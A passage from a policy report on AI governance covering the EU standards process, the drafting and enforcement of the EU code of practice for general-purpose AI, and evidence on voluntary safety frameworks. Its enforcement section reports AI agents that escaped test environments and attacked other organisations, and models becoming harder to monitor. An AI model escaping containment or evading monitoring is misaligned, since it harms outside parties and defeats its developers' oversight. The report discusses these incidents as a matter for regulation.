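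The complainant described the making of AI standards as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It argued that texts with legal effect should come from a process that meets the standards of public lawmaking. In particular, it wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish minutes and working documents
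- improve the balance of interests

It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission told the campaign group in August 2025 that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing who employed the experts. It later told the Ombudsman, however, that five officials in the AI Office unit, and a few colleagues elsewhere, could log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its files. The Commission may be right that it does not legally hold those files, but its officials could read documents unavailable to the public.

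In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, but its main legal argument was that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that reasoning, the public has had a claim to see EN 18286 since October 2026, but not the drafts, the minutes or the experts' contributions. The Commission added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright and whose national members sell the standards.

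It also rejected copying its rules for expert groups, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. An engineer from an AI company could hardly do so on a committee that sets rules for AI companies. That is a valid objection to the expert-group rules, but not to a rule that people must disclose their employer, which would not exclude anyone. NIST published the names of its consortium's first members without driving companies away.

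The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, by contrast, restricts what participants may disclose about meetings. If they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they need consent to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. This may help people speak frankly, but it also means that an academic who sees a company's employee remove a safeguard from a draft cannot freely tell the public who did it.

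The Commission defended the process by pointing out that anyone can review a draft during the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform people, with a website for JTC 21 and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. But the October measures weaken the Commission's argument, because public comments on a late draft may come too late for the first version.

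The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, and the Ombudsman wrote back in May about a meeting. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. Her request concerns the organisations that write the standards but is addressed to the Commission, so she evidently regarded their openness as partly the Commission's concern. Her requests are not binding. This one came too late for EN 18286, which the Commission had cited six weeks earlier, but in time for most of the other standards.

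The Commission's standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured that relevant groups are represented and can take part effectively. The Commission could ask for each report to include the number of experts by type of employer, with consultants counted under the clients who pay them. It could then publish these figures without releasing any drafts or removing the companies from the committee.

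## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, written by appointed experts

The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 experts to write a code of practice, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts. The experts finished a little over nine months after the first meeting, while CEN and CENELEC needed more than three years to produce one standard for high-risk AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the same legal duties, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to punish them if they fail.

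### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The usual procedure for writing a standard would have taken much longer, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A committee would also have had little to standardise, because even basic risk management was not yet common practice among developers. CSIS expected the code to apply only until harmonised standards could replace it.

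Lawmakers told the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting, and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked the drafts therefore couldn't assume it would avoid common rules if the code failed.

According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards working in private, but public and political pressure led it to open the process. In July 2024 it invited anyone interested to apply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how the office then picked chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups from the independent experts who had applied. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and governance inside companies.

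Most of the 13 were academics. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford, chaired the one on governance. Markus Anderljung, one of her vice-chairs, came from a think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The Commission calls the chairs independent, but doesn't say in its description of the process whether it paid them or how it dealt with conflicts of interest. It would help to know both, because so much university and think-tank work depends on outside funding. The chairs' names were at least public from the start, so anyone could look up their employers, which is harder to do for the experts on the CEN-CENELEC committee.

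At the first meeting, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants. Industry accounted for 21% and model providers for 4%, or about 40 people. The participants didn't write the text, so these shares are a weak measure of influence. Each working group had about 300 members, who could answer polls, submit written questions, fill in a questionnaire or ask to speak. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting.

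Model providers could do all of this and also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. CSIS predicted early on that these workshops would have the frankest exchanges and that the chairs would take the providers' feedback very seriously.

### The drafts, and a final text ten weeks late

| Date | What the drafters or the AI Office did | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
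| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opened a consultation, which drew more than 400 responses | Until 18 September |
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting of all participants, online | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Two weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Almost four weeks, over Christmas |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 19 days |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | None |

The legal deadline was 2 May 2025, so the code came ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

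The early rounds were very fast, which favoured organisations with staff to spare. Participants sent in 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Divided equally among the 13 experts, that would have been about 27 each. The experts had three weeks to read the submissions, agree on changes and publish a new draft. The AI Office helped, and had announced that it would also bring in consultancy firms. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, two lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini, wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they had no problem with consultants doing administrative work but did not want them to filter the comments and draw conclusions from them.

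The third draft had 18 commitments, two on transparency and copyright and 16 on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final code has 12, partly because the drafters merged some commitments. They also dropped the performance indicators they had begun to include in December, which would have helped outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises. In its assessment, the Commission accepted the omission because companies were only starting to apply the code, but it encouraged them to develop indicators later.

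The code appeared more than three months after the comment period on the third draft closed at the end of March. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused because of criticism and that consultations with providers took place in the meantime. The other participants had no further draft to comment on. This period matters most for judging who shaped the code, but less is on record about it than about any earlier round.

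### What signatories promise

The code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in and updates a standard form about its model. Under the copyright chapter, it adopts a copyright policy, keeps its web crawlers away from known piracy sites and respects technical barriers such as paywalls. These two chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models may pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

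A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risk, and applies it to each model. It identifies the risks, imagines how each could come about, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four categories that every signatory has to examine closely:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
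- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

The code covers loss of control, which brings it closer to alignment than the harmonised standards that the Commission has ordered. Companies must consider the possibility that their models will act against their developers' wishes. But the code doesn't include a conclusive test for this or a risk limit that applies to every company. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do under NIST's framework, although signatories to the code must give theirs to a regulator, which can question them.

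The first draft tried to go further. CSIS found that it called for tiers of severity, including one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards, but did not define the tiers. Thirteen people could hardly have defined them in a few months, since frontier AI has nothing like aviation's decades of accident records.

### How the duty to use outside evaluators changed

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it doesn't specify that anyone outside the company must take part. When the AI Office raised third-party audits in its 2024 consultation, Padova and Thess objected that such audits went beyond the code's core purpose.

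The chairs' first draft still had independent experts take part in testing before and after a model's release. These experts could come from the AI Office or elsewhere, and the chairs asked participants what would make an evaluator suitable. CSIS pointed out that there were very few such experts and suggested that the government AI safety institutes might help.

By the third draft, outside assessment was a commitment of its own. Companies would obtain it before putting a model on the market, with some exceptions, and would help outside researchers examine the model afterwards. In the final code, the duty to have outside evaluators test a model is in an appendix on how to carry out evaluations. That looks like a demotion, but the appendices are part of what companies sign. The exceptions have more effect than the position, and the final text has two:

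1. The company doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the process.
2. If the company searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose outsiders have tested a developer's model for biological and cyber risks, and its successor is no better at biology but much better at hacking. The developer could use the first exception for biology, but would need new outside tests for hacking. If the few groups able to run those tests were all busy, the developer could rely on its own under the second exception and treat the results as less certain. It would decide how much less certain, though the AI Office could question that decision.

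Both exceptions address problems already visible in November 2024. The first draft's preamble stated that comprehensive measures were less necessary when a new model had the same capabilities as models already in safe use. The shortage of evaluators was also well known. The drafters could therefore have added these exceptions without pressure from companies, although companies had good reason to ask for them.

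It isn't possible to say who asked for changes to this clause. When the Commission announced the second draft, it reported that the chairs had concentrated on clarity, detail and proportionality, including adapting the duties to a company's size. With the third, the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility. These reasons apply to each draft as a whole, and neither announcement links a change in this clause to a comment. ISO committees, by contrast, have to record what they did with each comment.

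Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, called the finished code a strong foundation but wanted more detail on external evaluation. The code leaves much to negotiate, including how much time evaluators get and what they may publish. CAISI's experience shows that a thorough test can be carried out without the public learning anything from it.

### Complaints from both sides

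Critics of the process objected most to the providers' workshops. MediaLaws argues that these workshops gave the most powerful companies a hearing that civil society, academics and people affected by AI did not get, which casts doubt on the result's neutrality. It also raises the concern that some of the chairs neither came from the EU nor worked for an EU institution.

The Commission replied that the code is mainly addressed to providers, and promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. With the third draft, the chairs also announced plans for extra workshops with civil society groups and with companies that build on others' models. MediaLaws maintains that only providers were ever invited to a special workshop, which conflicts with the Commission's account unless the planned workshops were never held.

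The lawyers Padova and Thess had the opposite complaint, that providers, who made up 4% of the participants and had one set of workshops, should have been more prominent. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Padova and Thess also found the chairs "academically skewed" and worried that practical experience would count for too little.

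The wording of the Act supports separate meetings with providers, and these meetings are useful in practice because only a developer knows how long its tests take or what happens to a model when engineers add a safeguard. But the other participants couldn't challenge what a company told the chairs in a meeting they didn't attend, unless the minutes were detailed and arrived in time for the next round of comments.

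The end of the process is harder to defend. A group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute deletions on public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes their letter, which asked why the Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. The members did not claim to have seen this themselves.

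The drafts support part of their complaint. In the first draft, from November 2024, the chairs suggested that companies should publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. Under the final code, companies send these documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Academics checking a company's reasoning therefore have less material than they would have had under the first draft.

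Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology industry group, called the final code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the AI Act. He conceded that the safety measures were more streamlined than before, but thought some of the copyright provisions had got worse. Civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters had given in to companies too often.

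Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the companies' involvement as an advantage, saying the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its formal assessment, which found that the code was adequate and took due account of the people it affects. MediaLaws notes that the assessment largely avoided addressing the complaints about procedure.

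Both sides would probably have complained about almost any text, and each had a reason to exaggerate in case the Commission reopened it, so their complaints are weak evidence that the drafters struck a fair balance. Benifei signed the critical letter but also said that the final draft contained important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He argued that providers had won their concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

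The Commission could still answer most of the procedural criticism by publishing a comparison of the third draft and the final code, with a reason for each substantial change and the names of the organisations that requested it. The people who revise the code would then also know which provisions the first drafters had dropped on purpose.

### Who signed, and what signing brings

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach.

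Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code's publication, that it would not sign any part of it, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. The industry association had made much the same objection, but most of Meta's competitors signed anyway.

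Companies had practical reasons to sign. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes its demands easier to predict. A company that hasn't signed has to devise its own way of showing that it complies and persuade the AI Office that this is good enough. Only harmonised standards can bring a presumption of compliance, so MediaLaws and UGGC Avocats overstate the code's effect when they write that signing brings one.

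Refusing to sign may also help a company less than it hopes, because the AI Office may still measure it against the code. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply "with its three chapters another way". His firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office, so he is well placed to know what it asks for. Meta could reply that only the law binds it, but it would still have to explain why its own approach was as good, and the code is the obvious comparison.

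### Changing the code by interpreting it

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised the code's text. Under the Act, the AI Office should encourage reviews of the code, especially as standards emerge. So far the Office has mostly explained how it interprets the existing commitments, partly in a taskforce with the companies that signed.

At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on a model's use could inform risk assessment after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office allows companies to rely on clauses about marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Marginal risk is the extra danger that a model adds to what is already on the market.

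Without that reading, each company could justify a dangerous capability by pointing to a competitor's model that already had it, and the accepted level of risk would rise with every release.

The AI Office published a report of the meeting on 3 August, but the taskforce includes only the regulator and the companies, not the academics and civil society groups who commented on the drafts. These groups were also absent from the provider workshops, but at that stage a wider group of participants could still submit a different view.

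Outside analysis has also helped interpret the code. The report on Commitment 8 that the European Commission published in October 2026 interprets the commitment by its ordinary meaning, its purpose and the surrounding law, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. People who know how nuclear plants or airlines assign responsibility can do useful work of this kind, helping a company decide what a commitment requires without revising the code.

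### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had a year to adjust to their duties before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, the office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and the European Commission says these remain its first choice. If they aren't enough, the AI Office can use its formal powers, which include demanding access to a model and having it restricted or withdrawn. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. So if a company claims it couldn't find an outside evaluator, the AI Office can appoint one.

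These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

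In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

She described the first questions in more detail in Lisbon in November. The Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and she called such testing an obligation under the AI Act, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The explicit duty to use outside experts is in the code, with its two exceptions, and not in Article 55 of the Act. A commissioner was therefore describing a voluntary commitment as law only 16 months after the experts had finished writing the code. A company that hasn't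 signed the code might contest this, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to use outside experts.

On 6 November the AI Office sent those two companies further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

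Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. Even so, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. This seriously limits a system that relies on self-reporting, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

Three think tanks and campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, had urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the code fully. They pointed out that its most demanding commitments depend on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. SaferAI had joined a similar appeal before August. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

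A panel of independent experts gives the AI Office scientific help. It had held its first meeting by early August, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, now chairs it, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the Act, the panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no role for the panel in revising the code. The panel would be a natural body to ask for advice on a revision, particularly on what counts as a qualified evaluator.

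Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case could depend on whether the Act applies to what the agents did. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about this. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests rather than customer use. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

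The code might help the Commission here, because it covers a model's whole life cycle and both companies signed it. Their safety frameworks should show whether they had considered that an agent might break out of a test, and what they had planned to do about it. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If a court decided that the research exemption covered these tests, breaking a promise under the code would embarrass the companies but would not lead to a fine.

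## Whether published frameworks and standards change what developers do

Most AI risk frameworks, standards and codes are voluntary, so their value depends on whether developers act on them. Frontier developers cite such documents and write policies that resemble them. There is less evidence that they follow those policies when doing so would delay a release, and hardly any evidence that a framework or standard has made AI systems less harmful.

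### Four outcomes and the evidence for each

People can mean very different things when they say that companies have "adopted" a document, such as a standard that calls for outside experts to test each model before release.

| Outcome | What it would look like | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The document is cited | A developer mentions the standard in a policy or blog post | A text search |
| It is adopted on paper | The developer's own policy requires outside testing | The policy, including its exceptions and earlier versions |
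| It is followed in practice | Outsiders test every model, with enough time and access | Test records, confirmation from the testers, and a search for releases that skipped the step |
| It reduces harm | Fewer people are hurt than would have been without the standard | A count of harms, and a comparison with similar developers that did not adopt it |

Even good evidence that a developer follows a standard doesn't show that the standard caused the practice. A developer that had always used outside testers could adopt a standard for outside testing without changing anything, so a researcher also needs to know what the developer did before.

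The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) states that NIST's risk management framework "has been widely adopted both in the U.S. and globally". "Adopted" could refer to any of the first three outcomes. Because NIST lets users select only some of the framework's categories, even an accurate count of adopters would combine organizations that use it thoroughly with those that only mention it in a brochure.

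### What older management standards achieved

The best evidence comes from outside AI. ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) work much like ISO/IEC 42001, with outside auditors checking a company's processes. Economists and political scientists have compared certified and uncertified companies and found mixed results.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They matched companies on propensity scores, which estimate how likely a company was to adopt the standard given its recorded characteristics. Only about 0.6% of firms in the data used for matching adopted it in a given year. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving companies, adopters also had faster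 growth in sales, employment and pay.

These are benefits to the company and its workers. A frontier developer could enjoy all of them and still release a dangerous model.

Pollution is a closer comparison because it mostly harms people outside the company. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate cut their emissions more than those without one, even after statistical controls. The "weak sword" is the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions. Most voluntary AI standards have a similar weakness, so the finding is encouraging for them.

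In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club whose members share a good reputation. A factory that cleaned up on its own would pay the same costs without gaining that reputation.

*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, cites four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. It suggests that the effect may depend on how much a facility already pollutes. Heavy polluters might get certified to reduce public pressure and inspections, and then change little.

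### Why certified companies can look better than they are

Companies choose whether to get certified, which makes it hard to interpret comparisons between certified and uncertified companies. In a hypothetical group of 200 factories, half are well run and half are badly run. Each year, 5% of the well-run factories and 20% of the badly run ones have a serious accident. Sixty well-run factories and 20 badly run ones get a certificate that has no effect. The yearly accident rate would still be about 9% among certified factories and 15% among uncertified ones, because more of the certified factories were well run to begin with.

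The certified factories have seven accidents, a rate of about 9%, and the other 120 have 18, a rate of 15%. The certified rate is about two-fifths lower only because certification attracted the better factories. A careless researcher would conclude that certification had cut accidents by that much.

Matching, as Levine and Toffel did it, corrects for this self-selection if the data show what makes a company well run, but not if the real difference is how seriously the director takes safety, which no database records. Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. If the worst polluters are the most eager to be certified, certified factories may look no better than others even though the standard has improved them.

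On balance, the studies make it plausible that a weakly enforced process standard can change companies' behaviour somewhat, but they don't support a confident estimate of how much. The effect seems to depend on why companies joined.

### From a company's routines to a model's behaviour

A paint factory that starts servicing its filters on schedule will usually emit less, because the maintenance acts directly on the source of the harm. An inspector can check the result by measuring emissions at the chimney.

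The connection between following procedures and preventing harm is much weaker for a frontier model than for a factory. Even if staff follow their procedures carefully, researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will learn from its training, and it may behave differently in tests than in use. Developers also have no equivalent of emissions data for the harms that worry researchers most, since these are rare or have not happened yet. A developer will also have a new model next year, whereas a factory's filter will be much the same.

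Some AI harms depend on people's routine work. People configured the test environments that agents escaped from in the summer of 2026, and people had to read the logs and warn the victims. A management standard could plausibly improve that work, as ISO 14001 may have improved filter maintenance. It is a less promising way to keep the model from trying to escape.

### How frontier developers score

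Since 2025, three groups have scored AI companies on their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks 16 companies against eight commitments, which 15 made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the text of developers' own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' wider conduct, including safety research, treatment of whistleblowers and military work.

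| | Wang and colleagues | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | Safety frameworks only, in their 2025 versions | Public information up to 3 June 2026, and a survey |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Criteria | 30, each scored yes or no | 65, each scored from 0 to 100% and weighted | 37 indicators in six areas, with a letter grade for each area |
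| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Average of 53% | Median of 18% | Median of D− |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

OpenAI scored 83% in one assessment and 33% in another because the two used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any public evidence that met a minimum standard, while SaferAI compared the frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. A low score from SaferAI shows that a company promised little, not that it broke a promise. SaferAI also calculated that a developer that copied the best provision any company had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a lot of the gap is not due to missing science.

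Most of the remaining gaps are in the parts that would make a framework checkable. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development.

Some of the points Wang and colleagues awarded show how easily companies can keep a vague promise. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to NIST's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, thanks to their testing agreements with NIST's institute. Companies also averaged 92% on watermarking images and audio, but half of them made no models that produce either.

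Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The individual scores they report fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three got two-thirds of the points, and the other two must have got one-third each.

Self-selection appears here too. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business was already closer to the commitments. That seems more likely, since the White House first approached companies at the frontier, though signing early or joining the forum might have improved their conduct.

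### How far the scorers agreed

Two of the researchers working with Wang scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion separately. They gave the same score in 363 cases, or 75.6%, which they describe as substantial agreement. But two people handing out yes and no at random would also agree fairly often. If each said yes 53% of the time, they would agree in about 50% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

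κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement; 0.51 is usually considered moderate. The whole team then discussed and settled the 117 disputed scores. Each criterion is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a reader can trust the large gap between OpenAI and Apple, but the gap between Microsoft, at 73%, and Amazon, at 67%, is too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

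SaferAI instead had one researcher score three of the four areas and another score governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. That process improves consistency, but it can't show how often two people scoring independently would give the same score. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations, so a company can challenge any of them, including the scores for G42, which came third and whose framework SaferAI helped to write.

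The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The institute set no weights for the indicators. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every grader gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F.

The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its views. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. A careful developer might still oppose the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both the index and SaferAI's study, but the two results are not independent, because the index took its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI.

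### What public documents cannot show

All three assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A developer can score zero for security if it keeps its excellent security practices secret, or score highly for a well-written policy that nobody follows. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey.

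A framework can also contain every element that SaferAI looks for and still be useless. For example, a developer might set a precise capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. SaferAI's researchers checked whether a threshold existed, but not whether it was set at an appropriate level.

Outsiders can sometimes see that a developer has broken a commitment. SaferAI reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

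The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

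Revisions to commitments make compliance scores harder to interpret. A company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient, and an assessor who reads only the current version will find perfect compliance. Some changes may be justified, because an early threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. SaferAI wants developers to publish a log of changes with reasons, which would take little effort and help outsiders distinguish corrections from weakened commitments.

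An assessor would need access to internal records to go further. For ten recent releases, they could compare the date each required test finished with the date executives approved the release. Even this would not show what the company would have done without its framework. The EU code will not provide a good comparison either, because nearly all the large developers signed at least part of it and the few that refused still have the same legal duties.

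### How voluntary texts gain legal force

A voluntary document can acquire consequences when a legislature, court, auditor or customer refers to it, as happened with ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems. According to Nemati (2019), the US Environmental Protection Agency would reduce the penalty for a facility that broke the rules if it had an active environmental management system. That gave companies a reason to adopt one even if they cared mainly about avoiding penalties. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* warned that ISO 14001 "was not intended as a policy instrument" and could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability.

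Colorado tried something similar with its 2024 AI act. A company that used high-risk AI had to take reasonable care, and it could show this with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. The act also gave a company a defence against the state's attorney general if it followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001, and found and fixed the violation itself.

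No company ever used that defence. Colorado replaced the act on 14 May 2026, nearly seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, doesn't include the defence. It focuses on telling people when software influences a decision about them, explaining adverse decisions and offering human review. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation.

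Even Colorado's new AI law is partly on hold. xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. At both sides' request, a court barred the attorney general from enforcing either law until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The state had not adopted them by late October, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

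The law firm advises companies to keep the programmes they built to earn the defence, because the programmes are still sound governance. The Mondaq article similarly expects businesses to go on using frameworks as evidence of reasonable care. Researchers could test this by asking Colorado companies in a year or two which parts of their programmes they kept. If most of them drop the testing and keep the policy document, the legal incentive was probably the main reason they did the testing.

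Texas took a similar approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through internal review and otherwise substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the act refers to the profile's most recent version, a change that the White House orders NIST to make could alter what a Texas company must do to qualify for the defence.

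California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but companies still write the commitments themselves, and a cautious lawyer would advise keeping them vague. SaferAI notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is also small. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, and the EU could fine it several hundred million dollars.

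The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws that are in force or due to take effect. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that California also enacted SB 813 in 2026. An early version of that bill would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Under such a system, the certifiers' criteria would matter nearly as much as the statute, though legislators often change such provisions before a bill passes. Another Californian bill, AB 1405 from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors.

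More state laws may follow the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in five, including Texas.

### The White House accord

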